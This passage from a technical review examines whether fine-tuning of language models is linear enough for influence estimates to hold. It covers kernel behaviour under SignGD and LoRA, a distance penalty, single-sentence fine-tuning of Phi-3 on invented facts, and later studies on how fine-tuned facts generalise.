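The sum above assumes plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Early in training, when the learning rate is small and the weights have hardly moved, this division leaves little more than the gradient's sign. Every weight then moves by the same amount, either up or down. Malladi and colleagues call this simpler rule SignGD and use it in place of Adam. The kernel that describes it is

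$$K_{\text{sign}}(x, x_i) = \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_w f(x_i; w_0)\big),$$

and a step on example $x_t$ changes the output on $x$ by $-\eta \operatorname{sign}(\ell'_t)\, K_{\text{sign}}(x, x_t)$.

The size of the error no longer matters in this formula, so an example the model gets slightly wrong moves the output as far as one it gets badly wrong.

The sign-based kernel is also asymmetric. Suppose the output's gradient is (3, 0.1) on input A and (1, −1) on input B. The ordinary kernel is 2.9 in both directions, so for errors of the same size, training on either input affects the other equally. Under SignGD, a step that raises the output on B also raises the output on A by $2.9\eta$. But a step that raises the output on A increases both weights equally, and their effects on B cancel. The experiment with Phi-3 in the next section tests for the symmetry that the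 ordinary kernel predicts.

Batches also make it harder to trace data. In plain gradient descent, a batch's gradient is the sum of its examples' gradients, so the step can be divided among the examples. A sign-based update uses only the sign of that sum, which can't be divided in this way. If one example has a gradient of 3 for some weight and another has −1, the weight moves exactly as it would have without the second example, whereas removing only the first would reverse the movement. Malladi and colleagues derive their formula for one example per step, although they fine-tuned with batches of at least two.

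SignGD is a reasonable stand-in for Adam in short training runs. With 16 training examples per class, it matched or beat Adam on most tasks. Longer runs are less promising. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

### Why a familiar prompt favours kernel behaviour

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, pre-trained to fill in missing words. Two common methods turn it into a classifier of film reviews. Standard fine-tuning puts a new output layer on top of the last hidden state. Prompt-based fine-tuning appends "It was" and a blank to the review, then compares the model's logits for "great" and "terrible" in the blank.

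The prompt makes the task resemble pre-training, so the model starts with some ability to do it. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, RoBERTa-base with a prompt was right 79.0% of the time before any fine-tuning. Starting with a small error favours kernel behaviour, and the two-weight network from the previous section shows why. Its output is $v \cdot u \cdot x$, with $u_0 = 1$ and $v_0 = 2$. One gradient step changes both weights, and the output at $x = 1$ changes by

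$$v_0 \Delta u + u_0 \Delta v + \Delta u\, \Delta v.$$

The linearised model includes the first two terms but not the product $\Delta u\, \Delta v$. Both weight changes are proportional to the error, so the linear terms are too, while the product is proportional to the error squared. Take a training example at $x = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. If the output is too low by 1, the linear terms total 0.5 and the product is 0.02, or 4% of the linear change. If the output is too low by only 0.1, the product is 0.4% of the linear change.

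Malladi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks whose width tends to infinity. They call a task natural if the derivative $\ell'$ tends to zero on all its examples as the pre-trained network becomes wider, so an infinitely wide model could do the task without fine-tuning. If the task is natural and the network meets some technical conditions on how it scales with width, prompt-based fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour. The task is not natural for a model with a new, randomly weighted output layer, because that model makes errors however wide it is.

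There is little direct evidence that real tasks are natural. Malladi and colleagues compared the average size of $\ell'$ in RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. It was smaller in RoBERTa-large on four tasks, the same on two and larger on three. All the averages were between 0.25 and 0.56. They acknowledge that the test is imperfect because RoBERTa-large is also deeper. Still, these models seem far from the limit in which the theorem holds.

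### Tests on 14 language tasks

The 14 tasks included judging sentiment, sorting news and questions by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and recognising paraphrases. Each training set had 16 or 64 examples per class, and Malladi and colleagues repeated each experiment on five random training sets.

They ran three tests on each task. A task passed the first if a classifier that used only the kernel at the pre-trained weights reached 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. The second tested linearity over the whole of training. They put the fine-tuned weights into the formula for the linearised model, and the task passed if this model kept at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The third tested whether gradients stayed fixed. They computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning, and the task passed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was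 below 2.

The kernel classifier consistently passed 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning. The table gives percentage accuracies for seven tasks, with 64 examples per class and the Adam optimiser. The last column gives the linearised model's improvement as a share of the fine-tuned network's improvement.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearised model | Fine-tuned network | Share of improvement |
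|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| MR (film reviews) | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

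The linearised model was nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned network on the two-way review tasks, but much less accurate on entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). On MNLI, an entailment task, with 16 examples per class, its accuracy was 43.6%, lower than the 48.1% the model reached before fine-tuning. Influence estimates based on this linearised model would describe a change quite unlike the one fine-tuning produced.

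Fine-tuning consistently failed to show kernel behaviour on five tasks: QNLI, MNLI, SNLI, TREC (question types) and MPQA (short opinion phrases). On TREC with 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier reached 56.0% and fine-tuning with plain gradient descent reached 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. The TREC prompt adds only a blank and a colon, which barely indicates the task. In MNLI and SNLI, joining two sentences with "Maybe" often produces ungrammatical text. Many MPQA examples are only one or two words long, so "It was great" does not follow naturally.

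These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results and do not account for all of them. RoBERTa-base does much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI before fine-tuning, so the theory implies that these tasks should favour kernel behaviour. The model starts near chance on RTE, another entailment task, yet the kernel classifier does well there. Malladi and colleagues concede that the entailment results point to a "deeper mystery".

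Changing the prompt while keeping the task the same gives better evidence. With the usual prompt and 16 examples per class, fine-tuning with plain gradient descent reached 89.0% on SST-2 and the kernel classifier reached 88.3%. When the prompt was only a blank after the review, fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, but the kernel classifier fell to 78.3%. The network can evidently learn the task with either prompt, but when the prompt is unhelpful, it has to change in ways that the pre-trained gradients do not capture. Removing the prompt and adding a new output layer has a similar effect. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the kernel classifier was 2.8 points behind fine-tuning with a prompt and 16.4 points behind with a new output layer.

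### How strict the tests are

The passing thresholds are generous, and Malladi and colleagues say they chose them by hand for ease of presentation. A linearised model can pass after losing half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel can pass even if its entries change on average by more than their original size. With plain gradient descent and 16 examples per class, the average relative change was 0.14 on MR, 0.39 on SST-2 and 0.60 on Subj, a test of whether a sentence is subjective. The kernel's entries are inner products of gradients, so it is hard to call the gradients fixed when those entries have changed by 39%.

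The kernel also changed more with 64 examples per class than with 16 on six of the eight single-sentence tasks. On Subj, the change rose from 0.60 to 1.04. Larger training sets also meant more training steps in these experiments. Fine-tuning on five thousand examples could therefore depart further from kernel behaviour than any of these runs did.

On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, the kernel classifier came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam failed the linearity test on all five training sets. A kernel classifier can therefore do well on a task even when fine-tuning does not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have solved the task with kernel behaviour, but they selected the rate that gave the best accuracy, which was larger. Whether a network fine-tunes like a linear model thus depends on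 the training settings as well as the task.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of agreement. It depends only on which label gets the highest logit, so two models can have the same accuracy even when one's logits have moved twice as far as the other's. Tracing a change to its sources requires the linearised model to predict the size of the change correctly.

### A penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights

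Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to make fine-tuning linear. They add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$ to the squared error, as LQF does, but train the network itself. Their main theoretical result bounds how far this network's outputs can differ from those of a linearised model.

The bound uses four quantities. $E$ is the size of the pre-trained model's error over the whole training set. $L$ is the greatest rate at which the outputs can change as the weights move, and $L'$ is the greatest rate at which the gradients can change. The training time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If $\bar w_t$ denotes the linearised model's weights at time $t$, the bound on the training examples is

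$$\|f(X; w_t) - f^{\text{lin}}(X; \bar w_t)\| \le 2L^2 E \left(1 + \frac{4L'E}{\lambda}\right)\left(t - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

A model that starts with a small error has a smaller bound, which agrees with the argument about prompts. A stronger penalty reduces the term that contains $L'$, the part due to the network's curvature.

With the penalty, the bound grows with the square of the training time at first, and later in direct proportion to it. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the bound tends to $4L^2L'E^2t^2$, so without the penalty it grows with the square of the time throughout. With the penalty, the distance the weights travel never exceeds $2LE/\lambda$, however long training lasts.

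The bound is positive even when $L' = 0$, where the network is exactly linear, because the proof applies the penalty only to the network. The linearised model trains without it, so the two would reach different solutions even if they were the same function of their weights. Making the penalty very strong can't bring the bound down to zero either, because the network would stay at its pre-trained weights while the linearised model went on learning. Comparing two models with the same penalty would be a cleaner test of linearity.

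The theorem assumes a squared loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that $L$ and $L'$ hold within some distance $r$ of the pre-trained weights. If $\lambda$ is at least $2LE/r$, the weights never leave this region. With a weaker penalty, the guarantee holds only up to a certain training time. The proof also requires that the training error never rises. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore switch the penalty off whenever it might raise the error, although they prove the bound for a constant penalty.

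They do not show how large the bound is for a real model. Their experiments estimate how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, but $L$ measures its sensitivity to changes in the weights. The theory is best read as an account of what the gap depends on.

### LoRA experiments on RoBERTa-base

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA. Malladi and colleagues had already shown that LoRA should preserve kernel behaviour where it exists. At the start of training, LoRA in effect applies a random projection to the gradients. If the rank is high enough, this projection roughly preserves the gradients' inner products, so the kernel stays nearly the same. Malladi and colleagues' proof covers plain gradient descent. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 8, a cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam, so their experiments fall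 outside the theoretical assumptions of both papers.

The table gives results for SST-2 and for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The distance is how far the weights moved from their starting values, and the gap is the difference between the network's outputs and the linearised model's.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy (%) | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy (%) |
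|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.67 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.15 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.24 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.44 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.57 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.59 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

On CoLA, the gap falls from 1.47 without the penalty to 1.06 with the strongest penalty, but accuracy also falls, from 79.67% to 74.59%. A penalty of 10 achieves most of the reduction in the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. On SST-2, the gap rises from 2.79 without the penalty to 3.40 with a weak one, then falls to 1.71 with the strongest. The penalty can make fine-tuning more linear by this measure, but it has to be fairly strong.

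The gap also shrinks much less than the distance. On SST-2, the weights end up about 7.5 times closer to their starting point with a penalty of 10 than with no penalty. The error of a first-order expansion falls roughly with the square of the distance, so it should be about 56 times smaller. The measured gap is only 17% smaller, so most of it probably doesn't come from the network's curvature. If the experiment followed the theory and trained the linearised model without the penalty, the gap would come largely from penalising one model and not the other.

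### Larger generative models

RoBERTa-base is small, and both studies measured linearity only on classification tasks. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT-125M, which generate text, to study whether the kernel predicts accuracy, but they did not report the gap for these models. Other researchers have since tested much larger models, usually to justify a faster way of choosing training data.

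Several of these tests found small errors when the weights stayed close to their starting values. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports negligible first-order errors for models with 7 to 34 billion weights, on SST-2 and a coin-flip task. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) measured the errors after the weights had moved by 0.05% to 0.25% of their overall size. These results are useful only if real fine-tuning keeps the weights that close to where they started.

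In a more practical test, the same work on ensembles used the linear approximation to predict how well Llama models with up to 8 billion weights would perform after fine-tuning on 50 random combinations of three datasets. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was at most 0.6. So a linear approximation can have a small error on each output and still be a mediocre guide to which data will help. This matters for influence estimates, which depend on small differences between examples.

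Choosing a different expansion point may make the linear approximation more accurate. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) first fine-tuned a model on all available tasks, then expanded around the resulting weights to estimate the effect of training on subsets. The approximation held across twelve language models. This expansion point is more like that of an influence function than that of a model linearised at its pre-trained weights.

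*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared the actual change in the loss at each training step with its first-order prediction. The error was small in most settings. It was larger in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, when the weights were stored in 32-bit precision. Even there, the higher-order part of the change stayed smaller than the first-order part. This supports something close to the linearity condition, but it does not test whether the gradients stay fixed over thousands of steps.

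The evidence on fixed gradients is mixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changes size during fine-tuning but hardly changes direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the kernels before and after. If so, predictions from the pre-trained kernel would get the size of each example's effect wrong but the relative effects about right. However, a high cosine similarity can be misleading. Two kernels whose entries are all close to 10, with unrelated deviations of about 1, also have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though the deviations are what distinguish one training example from another.

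*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. The kernel, computed on 256 samples, barely changed under reinforcement learning but changed substantially more under supervised fine-tuning. The second result is discouraging for tracing data, because a supervised dataset has a fixed set of examples whose influence one might want to know.

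### What happens to the hidden states

All these tests concern outputs, losses or kernels, whereas tracing data to an internal representation requires the change in a hidden state to be predictable. If a network's output is the product of its last hidden state and a vector of output weights, the output's gradient with respect to those weights is the hidden state itself, so the hidden state could not change if that gradient stayed exactly the same.

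But the fixed-gradient condition only requires the gradient to stay approximately the same, and a small relative change in the hidden state can still matter. When LQF fine-tuned the two-weight network, the hidden state at $x = 1$ rose from 1 to 1.05 and the gradient moved from (2, 1) to (2.025, 1.05). Most people would call that gradient nearly fixed, but the 5% rise in the hidden state is the change that the influence calculation divided between the two training examples.

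In a wide network, even smaller changes can matter. Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 units, each with an activation of about 1 and an output weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If fine-tuning moves every activation by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, each activation changes by only about 1%, but the output rises by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$. In the infinite-width limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, the output can change even though no single unit's activation does.

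In the example with 10,000 units, the output weights form a vector of length 1, so the output is the projection of the hidden state onto that vector's direction. The projection onto a concept direction close to this one would also shift by about 1, while the projection onto a direction perpendicular to the hidden state's movement would not shift.

The network changes even less in the limit that Malladi and colleagues study. They prove that gradients stay fixed partly by showing that the change in every layer's activations vanishes as the width grows. The change in the output also vanishes, because a natural task leaves the pre-trained network with almost nothing to learn. Their formal definition therefore divides the change in output by the size of the initial error before checking whether it is linear. As a result, the theorem guarantees linear fine-tuning only in a limit where there is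 hardly any change to trace.

Researchers disagree about how much a theory of this kind can explain. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that once the kernel is frozen, nothing that happens inside the network affects training, and that this cannot be the essence of deep learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that even when individual weights stay at their starting values, one can define features that capture correlations between data points and change during training. These features are defined differently from the activations of single units, so the two positions are compatible.

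A real pre-trained model is far from either limit. RoBERTa-base has hidden states with 768 activations, and applying the calculation for 10,000 units to this width gives a change of about 3.6% per unit. Pre-trained weights are also structured differently from random initial weights, so some units or directions may change a lot. Neither the theorem nor the experiments rule this out. Malladi and colleagues measured between two and six logits per task, and a 768-dimensional hidden state can change, linearly or otherwise, in many directions that do not affect those logits.

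Linearity in the hidden states therefore needs to be tested separately. The linearised model predicts that the hidden state will change by $J(x)(w_T - w_0)$, and the actual change is $h(x; w_T) - h(x; w_0)$. Automatic differentiation can compute the predicted change for a given input without building the full Jacobian, and the actual change can be measured by running the model before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the projections of the two changes onto a concept direction would show whether the approximation holds for that projection, even if the model's outputs have failed a linearity test.

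## Fine-tuning Phi-3 on one sentence at a time

The most direct way to measure one example's effect on a model is to fine-tune on that example alone and see what changes. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) does this with a small image classifier and with Phi-3, a language model with 3.82 billion weights. The experiment measures real changes, which a linear approximation should predict, and needs neither a Hessian nor a linearised model. Matelsky and colleagues concluded that models that learn facts by fine-tuning do not learn what follows from them. Later work that used much more training per fact supports part of this conclusion.

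### Influence as a measured change in loss

Let $w_i$ be the weights after fine-tuning the pre-trained model on example $z_i$ alone. The empirical influence of $z_i$ on another example $z_j$ is the change in loss:

$$E_{ij} = L(z_j, w_i) - L(z_j, w_0).$$

A negative value means that training on $z_i$ made $z_j$ easier to predict. Matelsky and colleagues reset the model to the same pre-trained weights before each run and collect the results in a matrix, with a row for each training example and a column for each test example.

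This is leave-one-out retraining for a training set of one, because removing the only example leaves the pre-trained model. The result is exact, but it does not carry over to a larger training set. For example, in the two-weight network from the section on LQF, the pair (2, 4) has no empirical influence, but adding it to the other pair halved how far the weights moved.

The method is computationally feasible for small datasets. Fine-tuning Phi-3 on one example takes less than a second, so five thousand examples would take under an hour and a half. Measuring the effect of each example on all the others would also require 25 million loss evaluations.

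Matelsky and colleagues deliberately ignore the network's internal state. They want to know how learning one statement changes the probability of others, and they measure this directly by comparing losses before and after training. The method also works on a model whose weights are hidden, if its owner allows fine-tuning and returns the logits. But a change in loss does not show what caused it. If training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" makes "a klarbu has a greev" more likely, the model may have connected the two facts, or it may simply have become more likely to write the invented word "klarbu". A researcher could also record hidden states in the same experiment, as studies that compare models before and after fine-tuning do.

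### Why one small gradient step gives symmetric influence

Under plain gradient descent, a step on example $z_i$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla_w L(z_i, w_0)$. To first order, the loss on $z_j$ changes by the product of its own gradient and this movement:

$$E_{ij} \approx -\eta\, \nabla_w L(z_j, w_0) \cdot \nabla_w L(z_i, w_0).$$

Swapping the two examples leaves the product unchanged, so $E_{ij} \approx E_{ji}$. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states the same result for a language model's log-probabilities, with an error proportional to the square of the learning rate.

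The symmetry holds for losses but not for outputs. Suppose the two-weight network, which doubles its input, trains on either (1, 3) or (2, 4.5), with half the squared error as the loss. Its output is too low by 1 on the first pair and by 0.5 on the second. A step on the first pair raises the output for the second by $10\eta$, while a step on the second raises the output for the first by only $5\eta$. But the first pair's loss is twice as sensitive to its output, so each step lowers the other pair's loss by $5\eta$.

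One sufficiently small gradient step gives symmetric influence in any smooth network, at any point in training. Matelsky and colleagues derive the symmetry from the neural tangent kernel and treat it as a sign of kernel behaviour. But it is evidence only that the network is nearly linear over that step, and does not show that the gradients would stay fixed during longer training.

This also limits what the symmetry can show about a model's understanding. Ideally, a model would learn more about elephants' hearts from "all mammals have hearts" than it would learn about mammals in general from a sentence about elephants' hearts. A single small step of plain gradient descent cannot produce that difference, however well the model reasons. The step can still make a correct conclusion more likely than an incorrect one, since this is a comparison between two effects of the same training example.

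### Single digits in a clothing classifier

The first experiment used a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Matelsky and colleagues fine-tuned it on a single handwritten digit from MNIST, using the digit as the class number, so a 7 was labelled as a type of shoe. They then measured the change in loss on other digits.

The influence matrix was nearly symmetric. Learning one example of a digit helped most with other examples of the same digit, and digits that the network confused, such as 2 and 9, influenced each other about equally. The gradient formula predicts this symmetry, which gives little information about longer training. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) provides more relevant evidence from another MNIST example, in which the gradient similarity between two inputs stayed fairly stable throughout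 training.

Matelsky and colleagues also added random noise to the pixels, hoping the network would learn less from a degraded image than from a clean one, but it learned about as much from both. They connect this with the symmetry, since training on a noisy image must then affect a clean one as much as training on the clean image affects the noisy one. But the noise result is a separate finding, because symmetry does not imply that the network learns as much from noisy images as from clean ones. Testing that requires comparing how a noisy and a clean training image affect the same test image, and those effects can differ even if the matrix is perfectly symmetric.

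### Invented facts in Phi-3

Any real fact may already be in a language model's training data, so Matelsky and colleagues made up words by joining random syllables. They put the words into templates about properties, set membership and causes. One template produced the sentences "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev", which together imply that a klarbu has a greev. They fine-tuned all of Phi-3's weights for one epoch with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so a single sentence took one gradient step and the longest items took a handful. They repeated each test with ten sets of invented words and averaged the results.

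The influence matrices were generally asymmetric, but the asymmetry did not follow the logic of the sentences:

- **Transitivity:** Training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" as separate sentences left "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A" equally likely. Joining the two into one training sentence partly fixed this.
- **Set membership:** After learning that A belongs to B and B belongs to C, the model was no more likely to state that A belongs to C than to deny it.
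- **Causal order:** Training on a chain of causes from A to Z made "A causes Z" no more likely than "Z causes A".

Influence was also spread widely. Relevant sentences had no more effect than irrelevant or contradictory ones, and much of the variation in effect depended on which invented words a sentence contained.

Matelsky and colleagues then put the same facts in the prompt without changing the weights, and the model did much better. It could identify the direction of a causal chain, and its influence matrix was more asymmetric than after fine-tuning in every set of facts. But prompting only partly solved the problem with set membership, where word order still mattered more than it should.

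The paper inconsistently describes the influence of fine-tuning as asymmetric in one place and symmetric in another. The comparison with prompting suggests that the influence is somewhere in between.

### Why asymmetry does not imply nonlinearity

The symmetry argument assumes plain gradient descent, a small step and a smooth network. The asymmetry in Phi-3 could come from breaking either of the first two assumptions, so it doesn't necessarily show that the linear approximation fails.

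A large step can cause asymmetry even in a linear model, because the loss is curved. In the two-weight network with a learning rate of 0.001, training on either of the two pairs above lowers the loss on the other by about 0.005. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on (2, 4.5) lowers the loss on (1, 3) by 0.385, while training on (1, 3) raises the loss on (2, 4.5) by 0.021. In the linearised model, the same steps lower the loss on (1, 3) by 0.375 and leave the loss on (2, 4.5) unchanged. Almost all the asymmetry therefore comes from overshooting the second target rather than from the network's nonlinearity.

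The optimiser is a more likely explanation for the asymmetry in Phi-3. As the previous section showed, the sign-based updates that approximate early Adam are asymmetric even when the gradients are fixed. Fine-tuning on one sentence for one epoch takes a single Adam step. On that step Adam has only one gradient to average, so its update is almost exactly sign-based.

Matelsky and colleagues name stochastic gradient descent in their formal set-up but do not report which optimiser they used for Phi-3. Their learning rate makes Adam, or something like it, seem more likely than plain gradient descent. In plain gradient descent, one step lowers the loss on the training sentence by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If that length is 10, a learning rate of one in a million lowers the loss by only 0.0001. With Adam, each of the 3.82 billion weights moves by about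 a millionth, and the same gradient could lower the loss by as much as 0.6. They chose their learning rate from a range in which training had a clear effect, which fits Adam better. This is only a guess, because the gradient length of 10 is an assumption and they plot the influences in arbitrary units.

If they did use plain gradient descent, such a small step should have given almost perfect symmetry. The asymmetry would then have to come from something else, such as clipping long gradients or training on two sentences separately but measuring their loss together. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent and with Adam would settle the question.

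Matelsky and colleagues acknowledge that their view of fine-tuning is based on linearisation, but they argue that the method is useful beyond the linear regime, because fine-tuning should respect logic whether or not the network is linear. This is right for the measurement itself, since $E_{ij}$ records what actually happened. But adding up the matrix's rows to predict the result of training on many sentences together does require linearity, because it assumes that each sentence would have the same effect after the model had learned the others. Their statement that researchers have verified the linear regime for a range of language models is also more confident than the mixed results on RoBERTa-base justify.

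### Whether one step can teach a fact

One tiny training step per fact is not enough to support the claim that popular models "cannot generalize or perform logic in the way they appear to". Before testing whether a model can use a fact, one should check that the model has learned it. Matelsky and colleagues do not report whether Phi-3 could complete "a klarbu is a" after training on that sentence.

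Small steps make chaining especially hard. To first order, the effects of two training sentences add up. But "a klarbu has a greev" follows only from the two sentences together, so correct reasoning requires an effect that neither sentence has alone. This interaction is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate tenfold shrinks the separate effects tenfold and the interaction a hundredfold. Even a model that could combine facts after thorough training might show no sign of it here.

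The loss can also hide small differences between similar sentences. "A klarbu has a greev" and "a klarbu does not have a greev" share most of their tokens, including the invented words, which are hard to predict. Training that makes those words more likely lowers the loss on both sentences.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, identify another problem with comparing losses between fine-tuning and prompting. One changes the weights and the other changes the input, so a lower loss under one does not mean the model has learned more. They instead test whether the model gives valid strings a higher probability than slightly altered, invalid ones. Matelsky and colleagues partly avoid this problem with losses by comparing correct sentences with incorrect ones, but their comparison of how widely influence spreads in the two settings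 is more vulnerable to it.

### Later comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting

Ghosh and colleagues taught 18 open models artificial languages defined by a grammar. They fine-tuned for 50 epochs and used the best epoch, and they criticise earlier comparisons for stopping after one. With enough examples, such as 512, every model separated new valid strings from invalid ones almost perfectly. Fine-tuning beat prompting on the language the model had learned, and the two did about equally well on altered versions of it. Models can therefore generalise from fine-tuning, at least when the task is to recognise a pattern shared by many examples.

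Drawing conclusions from facts is harder. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on information with putting the same information in the prompt. They trained for 200 to 1,000 steps with a learning rate 300 times that of the Phi-3 experiment. In one test, the training data gave the names of fictional celebrities before their descriptions, and the model then had to pick the name that matched a description. It was right almost every time with the training data in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right and always chose names that had been the answers in training.

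Prompting usually did better than fine-tuning on other tests too, but the results were less one-sided. After fine-tuning on syllogisms about invented things, the model scored above chance on the conclusions, and it could also reverse some facts that belonged to a larger body of related knowledge. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the training data and added them to the fine-tuning set, fine-tuning improved greatly and in many cases did better than prompting. So the model could make the missing inferences, but training on the original sentences did not lead it to do so.

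The finding that influence spreads to irrelevant sentences has held up well. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 unusual texts into ordinary training, one text per run. After learning a passage that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. This spillover was greatest when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of the text, and was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead.

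A surprising word produces a large error and so a large gradient, which may explain part of the pattern, though Sun and colleagues write that they do not yet understand the mechanism. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates in PaLM 2 cut the spillover by a median of 96% and left memory of the text largely intact, so most of the spillover is not necessary for learning the text. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) suggests that a similar spread of influence explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases from the training answer to another.

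### Facts that a model can state but not use

More recent studies check that the model has learned a fact before testing whether it can use it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on new biomedical and academic facts, one fact per 30-epoch run. They then asked the models questions that required chaining two facts. The table gives percentage accuracies on the biomedical facts. For the last column, they copied the model's hidden state for the entity in the question from one layer to another.

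| Model | Recall | Chaining | Chaining with the hidden state moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

The models recalled almost every fact but could rarely chain two of them. This supports Matelsky and colleagues' result on transitivity without relying on a single tiny step. Copying a hidden state adds no information, so the improvement shows that the model had stored something useful in a layer where the rest of the computation could not use it. The figures in the last column are an upper limit, because Dai and colleagues chose the layers that worked best. Even so, measuring only the outputs would have missed the stored information.

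Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a similar failure when the model had only one fact to learn. After fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, for example, a model could name the new country but often could not name the head of state of "the country she is a citizen of". Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of such questions, compared with just over half when using their original knowledge. The second fact was already in the model, so the difficulty of combining two new facts cannot explain the result.

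Models combine facts far more reliably when the facts are in the prompt. According to *ImplicitHop* (2026), models correctly answered at least 94% of questions that chained up to three facts from the prompt. When the facts were stored only in their weights, they correctly answered only 37–64% of questions that chained two, even though they had learned every fact. Difficulty combining stored facts therefore may not be specific to fine-tuning. The form of the training text matters too, since *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that changing the context in which a model learns a fact changes how it later retrieves it.

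Shi traced the failure to the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the new country. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the model finishes using this phrase, the hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. When Shi added a loss term that pulled this hidden state towards the one the original model computes when it reads the new entity's name, accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 62–71% across the three models. Ordinary fine-tuning had changed the probability of the new fact a lot but the hidden state needed to use it only a little. An influence estimate for that probability could therefore rank a training sentence as important even if the sentence had hardly changed the hidden state.

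## What influence functions estimate in a nonlinear network

Even for a well-chosen quantity, an influence estimate is useful only if it predicts how changing the data would affect that quantity. In logistic regression, the estimates usually agree with leave-one-out retraining, apart from the leverage error described in the section on LQF. In deep networks, they often disagree. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested networks of increasing size and found that the estimates were often unreliable. Bae and colleagues later found that the estimates were often accurate for a quantity other than the result of retraining.

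### Failures in deep networks

Basu and colleagues began with a small network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the measured effect of retraining. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 when training included weight decay and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, errors in approximating it cannot explain these drops.

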